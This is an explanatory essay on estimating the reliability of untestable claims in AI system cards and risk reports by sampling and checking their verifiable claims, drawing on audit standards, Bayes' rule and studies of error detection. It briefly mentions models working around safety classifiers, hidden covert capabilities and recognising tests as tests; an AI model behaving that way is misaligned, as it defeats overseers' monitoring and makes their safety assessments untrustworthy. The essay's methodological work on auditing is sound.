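# Judging the Unverifiable Claims in AI Safety Documents by the Errors in the Checkable Ones

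## What AI safety documents claim and who can check it

The most common safety document that AI developers publish is the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It usually comes out with the model and can run past two hundred pages. Anyone can check some of its statements with a calculator or a web browser. Others concern what happened inside the company or what the model might do one day, and most readers have to take those on trust. A reader who finds a mistake among the checkable statements has to decide how much less to trust the rest.

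System cards grew out of voluntary schemes for documenting machine learning. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the early forms. Datasheets covered training data, model cards covered the performance and intended uses of a single model, and system cards covered a whole product, often built from several models. Developers now use "system card" more loosely, for the main safety report on a new model. What they disclose has varied widely. Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model source by source, then described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. NTIA complained that readers can't tell whether such gaps come from an executive's decision or from the nature of the system.

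A risk report usually covers several models at once and argues about the worst outcomes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report's section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, is built from eight numbered claims. Two of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modeling is sufficient.

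That layout is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through one whose top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two narrower claims supporting it are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. They treat confidence in a claim as a probability. In a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

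Developers write all three kinds of document. The people who rely on them include business customers, outside researchers, government officials and the developer's own executives, who decide whether to release the model and may have little technical background.

### Checkers and their access

Whether a claim is checkable or unverifiable depends on who is checking it. A claim is checkable for a given person if they can test it with the access they have, and unverifiable for them if they can't, though someone with more access might be able to.

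A member of the public can read the document and the published works it cites, download the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and pay to use the released model.

An auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, and the amount can vary even when the auditor and developer stay the same. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a METR team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,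 2026) reports that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

The public saw much less of that study than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Readers could see METR's conclusions but had to trust METR about much of the evidence.

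Auditors also take some developer claims on trust. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR put to OpenAI about GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading, but this meant that part of the audit relied on the kind of developer claim that audits are meant to test.

A regulator's access depends on its legal powers, which differ from country to country. NTIA mentions confidential disclosures to government about large training runs, and European rules that require developers of high-risk systems to document their data sources, system architecture and testing procedures. The comparison below assumes a regulator that can compel records, interviews and access to the model. Its main advantage over an auditor is that it doesn't need the developer's consent, but its staff may not be able to make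 sense of the training logs.

### Five kinds of claim in one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of an AI safety document. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and gives Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

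Any reader can check the card's arithmetic and charts as well as an auditor or regulator can. Anthropic writes that the card reports evaluations in seven areas, and the list that follows has seven. It also writes that the new models beat their predecessors on "most" of the capability evaluations, which a reader can check by tallying the results. Readers can't do this when the card doesn't include the raw numbers. For example, Anthropic reports that certain kinds of misbehavior, such as working around safety classifiers, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. Both numbers behind that percentage come from Anthropic's own monitoring. An auditor with the logs could recalculate it and also ask what the monitoring was able to catch. A regulator could demand the logs.

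Citations and quotations are often just as easy to check. When Anthropic attributes its less favorable rating of alignment risk to reasons given in the August risk report, a reader can check that report for them. In the June *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic quotes its own February risk report, and a reader can compare the two passages in a minute. Private sources are harder to check. Anthropic also writes in the September card that METR's testing produced findings consistent with its own view of the risk from automated AI research. The public can check that only against what METR publishes, though an auditor or a regulator could ask for the rest. Quotations from a model are harder still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a quotation that had come from a different model. Anthropic removed it in April, but an outsider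 without the transcript had little chance of noticing the error.

Who can check a test score depends on the test. Anyone with the budget can run a public benchmark on Fable 5.1 and compare the results, allowing for differences in settings and some random variation. In biology and cybersecurity, Fable's safeguards interfere with testing, and ordinary customers can't buy Mythos. For a test of political influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and which the public can't run. An auditor could ask for that version or for the transcripts behind the score, and a regulator could require Anthropic to provide them. Anthropic took most of the scores for competitors' models from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards, so readers can check those against the cited sources.

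The public can't check most statements about training and internal procedure. Readers have no way to verify Anthropic's statements that it removed duplicates from its training data, conducts due diligence on that data, and works only with labor platforms that share its belief in fair pay. An auditor could read the data-processing code and interview the people who ran it if Anthropic agreed, and a regulator could require both. Anthropic also states that its web crawler follows the instructions that site owners post for crawlers, which a site owner can check against the site's own server logs. One violation would refute the claim, but a clean log from one site is little evidence of how the crawler behaves on others. Security measures are also mostly hidden from the public. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its checkpoints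 (saved copies of a model), but customers using the finished product can't see either.

Safety documents also contain judgements. In the September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers can question both whether Anthropic held the views it reports and whether those views were right. Anyone with the documents can investigate the first question. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk, but it wrote "low" in the summary of Fable 5's own card in June. An update between the two dates or loose wording might explain the difference.

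It is much harder to check whether the risk really is low, and an auditor mostly tests the support for that judgement. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 with the help of non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. More seriously, METR thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk from automated research was "very low", though it agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had come in since. A poorly supported judgement can still be true, which makes it harder to infer the truth of a judgement from the quality of the document. A regulator could go further than METR and demand drafts and internal objections, but no company record contains the true level of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's next card from outside and calls its risk ratings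 ultimately "a function of vibes", but adds that most of the time the resulting decisions are good.

### Claims closed to outsiders and claims nobody can test

Some claims are unverifiable only because the developer holds the evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence was consistent with both estimates, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. Finding this out required access to the private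 version, which METR had and public readers did not.

The extra access also mattered for the larger judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The third numbered claim in the August risk report's section on misalignment is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Even Anthropic's staff can't look this up, so they argue for it indirectly, from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how they trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. They also list ways the argument could fail. For instance, the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognize tests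 as tests more often. Full access to the company would give a checker better evidence than the public has, but it would not settle whether the claim is true, at least with present methods.

The reason outsiders can't check a claim affects how it could be wrong. If the authors can check it themselves, it can be false because they copied something wrongly, didn't look, or misled readers. If nobody can test it, even honest and careful authors can be wrong because the subject is hard. A wrong total in a table may therefore be decent evidence of carelessness but very weak evidence about whether a model has hidden aims.

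### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1, since it is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

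Suppose a developer states that its staff reviewed every safety incident before release. A reader can't test this statement but gives it odds of 4 to 1 of being true. The reader then adds up a table in the same document and finds that the total is wrong. Suppose 30% of documents contain such an error when a statement like this one is true, and 60% when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, so the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the probability falls from 80% to about 67%.

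If the table had added up, the ratio would have been 70/40, or 1.75, and the odds would have risen to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. A reader who would trust a document less after finding an error has to trust it at least a little more after a check that finds none.

But suppose wrong totals are equally common in both sorts of document, say 30% in each. Then the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 80%, however embarrassing the error is for the developer. What an error in a testable claim reveals about an untestable one by the same authors therefore depends on how much more often such errors appear in documents whose untestable claims are false than in documents whose untestable claims are true. The percentages in this example are invented. For real documents somebody has to estimate them, and the estimates may well differ between a statement about incident reviews and a judgement about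 hidden misalignment.

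## Listing the claims and choosing which to check

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of claims, so estimating one requires a list of the claims. System cards don't include such a list, so the checker has to make it, decide what will count as an error, and choose which claims to test. The list should come first, because a checker who has already seen the errors can easily, even unintentionally, draw it up in a way that makes them look common or rare.

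### Splitting the document into claims

Sentences are a poor unit for counting claims. *When A Beats B Needs Evidence* (2026), a paper on auditing performance claims about quantum software, notes that one statement can combine several pairs of competitors and several measures of success. For example, the sentence "the new model beats the old one in coding and biology" contains at least two claims, and one could be true while the other is false.

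It's less clear when to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, studied how to break chatbot answers into claims for fact-checking. They point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim per state, but that a checker could also extract "California exists".

The error rate can depend heavily on what counts as one claim. Suppose a table of 50 test scores has one wrong figure. The error rate is 100% if the whole table counts as one claim and 2% if each score does. A workable rule is to count the smallest statement that someone would check separately. Under this rule each score is a claim, but a background fact that nobody would check, such as the existence of California, is not. Other rules would also work, as long as the checker applies the same one to the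 whole document.

Splitting can also damage a claim by removing its context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. If the list says only that Smith supports government regulations, a fact-checker may find that he opposes them in healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by asking whether restoring the missing context would change the verdict. If a system card's statement that a model refused 98% of harmful requests holds only for requests in English with all safeguards on, the list should include those conditions.

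People disagree about which sentences contain factual claims. When three annotators sorted chatbot sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72 in the final round. Two people listing the claims in a system card should therefore try a few pages separately and compare their lists before doing the rest.

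Software can do much of this work. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, uses a language model to extract claims, but it discards sentences that it classifies as too ambiguous to interpret or as containing nothing verifiable. Discarding them makes sense for fact-checking, but in a safety document it could remove a judgement such as "the risk is low", which may be the claim readers care about most. It would also let a developer improve its record by writing vaguely.

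Some vague claims become testable when rewritten. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that, in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of a named policy. An auditor can test this against the mail and approval logs, but it is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. The checker should keep the original on the list so that nobody assumes it passed when only the narrower claim did.

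### Marking each claim twice

The first mark records who can test the claim: anyone, only someone with inside access, or nobody at present. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for annotating published AI test results, has a similar label for whether an outsider could rerun a test, and a separate one for who reported the result. An outsider may be able to rerun a test whose score the developer reported itself, but unable to reproduce a score from an independent laboratory.

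Few outsiders can test claims that require inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

The second mark records how much the safety conclusion depends on the claim. The checker supposes that the claim is false and asks whether the conclusion still follows. This is easier with a safety case, where the developer has already set out which claims support which. In the notation that Barrett and colleagues use, "substitution" means replacing a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, such as replacing "the model can't help an attacker" with "the model failed these hacking tests". The conclusion depends heavily on such steps, so they deserve a high mark. For an ordinary system card, the checker has to reconstruct the argument. Two readers may reconstruct it differently, so three grades are probably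 enough: the conclusion fails without the claim, becomes weaker, or doesn't change.

Without the second mark, checkers tend to choose claims that are easy to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against auditing "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". If a document falsely assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, sixty correct citations don't make up for that error.

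### Deciding what counts as an error

Financial auditors define what counts as an error before they start, and the definition depends on the purpose of the test. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international audit sampling standard ISA 530, gives the example of a payment that a company has entered under the wrong customer. An auditor testing the total that customers owe may reasonably not count this as an error, because the total is still right, but it might be important when assessing the risk of fraud.

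For a system card, the checker might accept rounding, count a published score as an error only if a rerun differs from it by more than random variation would explain, and count a citation as an error if the cited work doesn't support the sentence, even when the link works. The checker should also judge each claim as of the publication date, since leaderboards change.

Verdicts should include a third option besides right and wrong, as in Zhao's "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". A single genuine exception contradicts a claim about "every" email, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover all the emails and that each one complied. If some records are missing and the rest show no exceptions, the claim is undecidable.

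Sometimes a checker selects a claim that looked testable and then can't test it, perhaps because the developer has taken down the data. Under ISA 530, auditors count such an item as an error if no suitable alternative test is available. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, is slightly more lenient about account balances. Auditors can leave the item unexamined if counting it as wrong wouldn't change their conclusion. Otherwise they should consider other ways to get the evidence. They should also consider whether the reason they couldn't examine the item reflects on management's integrity. A checker of system cards could report the error rate twice, with and without the untestable items.

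The checker shouldn't replace a difficult claim with an easier one. ISA 530 allows replacements only when the test doesn't apply to the item, for example, when an auditor looking for payment approvals selects a check that the company had properly voided.

### An invented system card

The worked numbers from here on come from one invented system card, which its checker has split into 400 claims.

| Who can test the claim | Claims | Example |
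|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 160 | The model scored 83% on a public coding test |
| Only someone with inside access | 140 | Staff reviewed every safety incident before release |
| Nobody at present | 100 | The model has no hidden aims |

Real cards are probably much longer. In Metropolitansky and Larson's experiments, four extraction methods produced an average of about 46 claims each per chatbot answer, and a system card is many times longer than a chatbot answer.

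The checker is a member of the public who can test up to 60 claims, which is also the sample size in one of PCAOB's examples. The checker numbers the 160 publicly checkable claims, has a computer pick 60 at random, and tests all 60, including the dull ones.

### Random, stratified and directed selection

In a simple random draw like this one, every claim has the same known chance of selection, here 60/160, or 37.5%. The checker's hunches don't affect which claims are chosen, and the checker can use probability theory to estimate how far the sample is likely to be from the whole group. The main weakness is that a random draw can miss a small category of claims entirely. If only 4 of the 160 claims concerned biological weapons, the draw would miss all four about 15% of the time.

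In stratified selection, the checker divides the claims into groups of similar claims and draws at random from each. Suppose a document makes 160 claims, of which 120 are numbers and 40 are citations. A proportional sample of 60 would have 45 numbers and 15 citations. A checker more worried about the citations could draw 30 of each, giving every number a 25% chance of selection and every citation a 75% chance. The checker would then have to calculate each group's error rate and weight it by the group's share of the 160 claims, because pooling the 60 results would give the citations too much weight.

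A simpler method that often tempts checkers is to take every fourth claim from a random starting point. IAASA accepts this as long as the interval doesn't match a pattern in the material, but in a system card it easily could. If a table compares four models in each row, every fourth score belongs to the same model. Another tempting method is to leaf through the document and pick claims without any system. Auditors may do this unless they want to use probability theory, but they must not skip items because they are hard to find.

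Directed selection means choosing claims to check because they look important or suspicious. It is usually the fastest way to find errors, but it is a very poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose a document has 200 checkable claims, of which 10 are wrong. An experienced reader checks the 20 that look oddest and finds that 8 are wrong. Applying that 40% error rate to the whole document would give 80 errors instead of 10. The estimate is too high because the reader is good at spotting errors, and only 2 of the remaining 180 claims are wrong. A reader with poor instincts could underestimate the errors by concentrating on numbers that the developer had already proofread.

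The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lets auditors select items that are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, but does not let them project the results to the whole population. *Auditing Standard ASA 500*, from Australia's AUASB, goes further and treats such a selection as no evidence about the remaining items.

That may be a bit too strict for a reader of system cards, who might learn something from the kind of error even when the number of errors means little. But Bayes' rule supports similar caution. If a determined search would find a mistake in almost any long document, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the reader's trust. People who hear about an error on social media are often in this position, because they rarely learn how many claims the finder checked without finding a mistake.

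Directed selection is still right for the claims that matter most. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving it to a sample, and to keep such items out of the sampling. The checker of the invented card can similarly test any crucial claims that the random draw missed and list those results separately. Only the 60 random results go into the error rate estimate.

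### Claims with no chance of selection

Both ISA 530 and AS 2315 require every item in the population to have a chance of being selected for the sample. The population is the whole set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The reader of the invented card wants to draw a conclusion about all 400 claims, but 240 of them have no chance of entering a public checker's sample. An auditor with full inside access could sample from 300 of the claims, but no one could sample the other 100.

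Drawing the sample from all 400 claims wouldn't help. On average, 60 random claims would include 24 that anyone can test, 21 that require inside access and 15 that nobody can test. If a public checker followed ISA 530 and counted the 36 claims they couldn't test as errors, the card's error rate would be at least 60% even if every claim were true. The rule makes sense when an invoice is occasionally missing, but here it would measure how much of the card the public can check.

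Under IAASA's guidance on stratified samples, auditors can project the results from one group only to that group, and they need further evidence for the others. The reader is in a similar position, because the invented card has three groups of claims and the public checker has sampled one. Facts that the developer left out aren't in any of the groups, so no sample of the list can find them. Sampling theory therefore supports a conclusion only about the 160 claims in the sampled group. To conclude anything about the other 240, the reader has to assume that whatever caused the errors in the first group also affected the others, for example because the same people wrote all three with the same care.

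### Epistemic spot checks

Readers of non-fiction make a similar assumption when they look up a few facts to decide whether to trust a book. The blogger Elizabeth van Nostrand turned this habit into a method, the "epistemic spot check". In *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), she describes it as sampling a book's claims and checking whether they are true, "with the assumption that the sample is representative of the whole".

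Van Nostrand used spot checks to rule out obviously wrong or badly formed work before spending much time on it, and to get to know the subject. In an essay on what makes writing easy to check, she explains that a spot check isn't a complete test of correctness. She also looks for "load-bearing" claims, the ones a work's conclusions depend on, which is much the same idea as the second mark above.

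The sampling is weak by an auditor's standards. *Epistemic Spot Check*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where the method became popular, recommends checking a few claims from the beginning of a book and expecting the rest to be similar. For *Martyr Made*, a history podcast, Van Nostrand checked the 90-minute prologue of a 30-hour series, plus some claims central to its argument that she remembered from later episodes. Auditors call checking only the prologue block selection, and IAASA rules it out for most sampling because neighboring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. Picking out the later claims is directed selection. Neither gives an error rate for the whole series, though both may be good enough for deciding whether to keep listening.

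Some of her cases also show how a false claim can pass a check. One book stated that nobody built bigger ships than the Romans until the 15th century. A web search seemed to confirm this, and Van Nostrand and three other people accepted it at first. She caught the mistake only because she knew enough about medieval China to look up the size of Chinese ships.

Her most useful case for readers of safety documents is a pair of books on the fall of the western Roman Empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both passed their spot checks almost flawlessly, but they explain the collapse very differently and barely discuss each other's explanations. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's. They can hardly both be right about the main cause, so at least one author got the small facts right and the big judgement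 wrong. Two books aren't much evidence, but they suggest that a system card's overall risk rating, which is also a big judgement, could be wrong even if the card's small facts are right.

In an online discussion of Van Nostrand's method, a commenter suggested checking many books briefly and using statistics to find what predicts a reliable one, such as the author's credentials, the publisher or the density of citations. Van Nostrand disliked the idea because she wanted to look for the truth directly instead of relying on proxies. She also argued that authors would game any published measure, for instance by adding citations. The commenter replied that a spot check is itself a proxy, since it uses a few claims to predict the accuracy of the rest, and that a few checks might predict it less well than facts about the author or publisher.

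The commenter was right about the logic. Van Nostrand's own definition includes the assumption that the sample is representative. One could test that assumption by checking a few claims in each of many books, checking the rest later, and seeing how well the first result predicted the second. Her point about gaming is a good reason to distrust citation counts, but it doesn't show that spot checks work. Neither offered any data. The test would be harder to run on system cards than on books, because checking many of the remaining claims would have to wait until someone released the records or found a way to test them.

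## Estimating how many errors the document contains

The checker has tested 60 of the invented card's 160 publicly checkable claims and found 3 errors. Before extrapolating to all 160, the checker has to allow for errors that the tests missed.

Auditors have detailed rules for projecting errors from a sample to the whole, but they worry less about missing errors in what they examine. The PCAOB calls this a "nonsampling risk" and says that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That may be true for trained staff comparing invoices with ledgers, but experiments suggest that the risk is much higher for people looking for errors in scientific papers.

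### How many errors people miss

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of one published paper on a stem cell treatment for heart failure. A discrepancy meant two or more statements that couldn't all be true. For example, one table showed patients' oxygen use falling from 1,546 to 1,539 but gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

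The paper contained 39 discrepancies, so the 260 readers had 10,140 chances to notice one. They noticed 474, or 4.7%, and 62% of the readers found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with grade −24.8 heart failure, on a scale with no negative grades. Cole's team had already studied the paper at length and knew of 37 discrepancies, but the readers found two more.

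Half the readers were medical students, and the median reported time was 20 minutes. Experience and effort helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. Cole's team had asked readers to look for discrepancies, but many said afterward that they had focused mostly on what the results meant.

Peer reviewers seem to do better, though they still miss most errors. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports changed this.

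*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the nine. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at 10 studies of reviewer training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

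A spot checker has an easier job than these readers and reviewers, who had to decide where to look in a whole paper. Someone who has already picked out the claim "the change was −29.3" to test will almost certainly do the subtraction. The detection rate for a spot check should therefore be well above 5% or 30%, but it won't be 100%, since the false claim about Roman ships got past four people who had specifically looked at it.

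The low rates do apply to someone who just reads a system card. If the card contained 8 errors and the reader had a 4.7% chance of noticing each one, the reader would miss all 8 about 68% of the time. Reading a card and noticing no errors is therefore very weak evidence that the card is accurate.

### AI models as checkers

AI models now find a larger share of planted errors than the human reviewers did, although the papers and the errors were different. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5, which found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in copies of five AI papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems found 71 and the worst found 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got almost the same best result, 71.6%,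 on papers from eight fields.

Combining checkers helps because different models miss different errors. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 out of 100. The seven errors that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One of these deletions was the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions.

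Average detection rates can hide large differences between kinds of error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, performed best on the astrophysics papers. It caught 80% of the numerical errors there but only 47% of the citation errors, although it retrieves and reads the cited papers. No other system caught more than 27% of those citation errors. Skepthical missed most of the rest because it never selected the claims for checking, so a checker who lists the claims first should avoid many such misses.

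Instructions made a large difference too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it only for a referee report. When they gave it detailed instructions on what to check, it found 61% and wrote its own scripts to test the numbers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two weaker models found 12.1% of 145 verified errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify what they read, which was still too few to make them useful.

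A checker that flagged every sentence would have a perfect detection rate, so false alarms matter as well. Litvak didn't measure them, but the systems that found the most errors also tended to make the most comments. When Nguyen and colleagues put one system online, users complained mainly about false alarms and nitpicking. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

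*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes an automated checker for scientific manuscripts that caught 67 of 68 planted reference errors with no false alarms. But when an AI judge reviewed the tool's top findings on real papers, it rejected 60% as false alarms and confirmed 14%. The tool often searched for references by title alone, which didn't work well.

Even a fairly good checker can raise more false alarms than it finds real errors, because most claims are correct. Suppose an AI checker finds 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. If 8 of the 160 publicly checkable claims on the invented card are wrong, it will find 6 of them and also flag about 8 of the 152 correct ones. Someone has to confirm each flag before it counts as an error.

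If confirming every flag would take too long, the checker can confirm a random selection and correct the total:

errors present ≈ flags × share of flags that are real ÷ detection rate

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. Team members examined 316 flags and confirmed 263 (83.2%). With the 60% detection rate, this suggests about 6.5 real errors per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60). The estimate is rough, partly because the 316 flags came only from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious.

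The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Even allowing for false alarms, this suggests that most long technical documents contain a mistake.

Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and results on scientific papers may not carry over to system cards, so a checker who needs a detection rate should measure it.

### Measuring a detection rate by planting errors

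The experimenters' method also works on a small scale. A colleague takes an old system card, changes 20 of its checkable claims, and records the changes. The checker then tests those claims, mixed with unaltered ones, without knowing which were changed. If the checker finds 15 of the 20 errors, the detection rate is 75%.

Planting twenty errors gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors the checker finds. If the checker finds 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 51% to 91%.

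The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because crude errors make a checker look better than it is. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to write subtler ones. The references that *sciwrite-lint* caught so reliably were broken or entirely fake, and such references are easier to spot than a real one that doesn't support the sentence citing it. For a system card, the colleague could swap two digits in a score, credit a result to the wrong model, or drop a condition from a quoted finding.

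Because detection rates vary so much by type of error, a checker with enough time should measure separate rates for citation errors and numerical errors. Litvak considers a similar correction for estimating how common each type of error is. If systems catch only 10% of some type, he would multiply the number they found by ten. He points out that this fails for errors no system can catch. If the detection rate is zero, finding no errors is compatible with any number of them.

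### Measuring a detection rate with two checkers

The other method doesn't require planting anything. Two people check the same claims without talking to each other and then compare their lists. Suppose Ann finds 6 errors, Ben finds 5, and 3 errors are on both lists. Ann found 3 of Ben's 5 errors, so her detection rate is about 60%. If her 6 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 10:

errors present ≈ 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

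Together they found 8 different errors (6 + 5 − 3), so they probably both missed about 2 more. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

When the numbers are this small, the estimate depends heavily on how many errors both Ann and Ben found. It would have been 15 if they had both found 2 of the same errors, and 7.5 if they had both found 4. False alarms also distort the estimate. If one of the errors that only Ben found was not really an error, the estimate would fall from 10 to 8.

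The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error that Ann found than one she missed. This is often untrue, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. In Cole's study, a few discrepancies attracted most of the attention. Easy errors increase the overlap between Ann's and Ben's findings, which makes both checkers look more thorough than they are and makes the estimated total too low.

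Zubeldia and colleagues measured this problem on the astrophysics papers by calculating how strongly each pair of AI reviewers agreed about which errors they caught. The pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they caught exactly the same errors. Suppose a document contains 20 errors and two checkers find 10 each. If they work independently, they will share about 5, and the formula gives 20. If they score 0.4 for agreement, they will share about 7, and the formula gives about 14.

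Choosing checkers who work differently reduces the problem. Skepthical and Claude Code, which use different methods, had a correlation of only about 0.04 on citations and on numbers. A person could recalculate the tables by hand while an AI agent writes code to do it. But even different checkers may miss the same omission, and the formula leaves out errors that neither could have found.

### Projecting from the sample to the group

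In the examples that follow, the checker of the invented card has a detection rate of 75%.

The simplest estimate ignores missed errors. The checker found 3 errors in 60 of the group's 160 claims, which is 5%, and 5% of 160 is 8. Dividing 3 by the fraction checked, 60/160, also gives 8. The PCAOB gives a similar example in dollars, in which an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and divides by the fraction tested to get a projected overstatement of $60,000.

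At a 75% detection rate, the sample probably contains 4 errors, including the 3 found. That raises the projected error rate to 6.7% and the projected total for the group to about 11 (8 ÷ 0.75). If the detection rate came from the test with 20 planted errors, the uncertainty in that rate alone means the total could be anywhere from about 9 to 16.

Chance adds more uncertainty, since another random 60 claims might have contained one error or six. Statisticians account for this by calculating an upper limit, which is the highest true error rate at which a sample this good would not be surprising. If 12.4% of the claims had errors that the checker could detect, a random sample of 60 would turn up 3 or fewer only 5% of the time, and even less often at higher rates. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 12%, or 20 of the 160 claims.

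The 60 checked claims are more than a third of the total, but this calculation treats them as a tiny part of a huge group. Since the checker already knows the results for those 60, only the other 100 are uncertain. The finite-population correction allows for this and lowers the limit to 17 claims, or about 11%. The usual formula is simpler and slightly cautious, so the 12% figure is good enough here.

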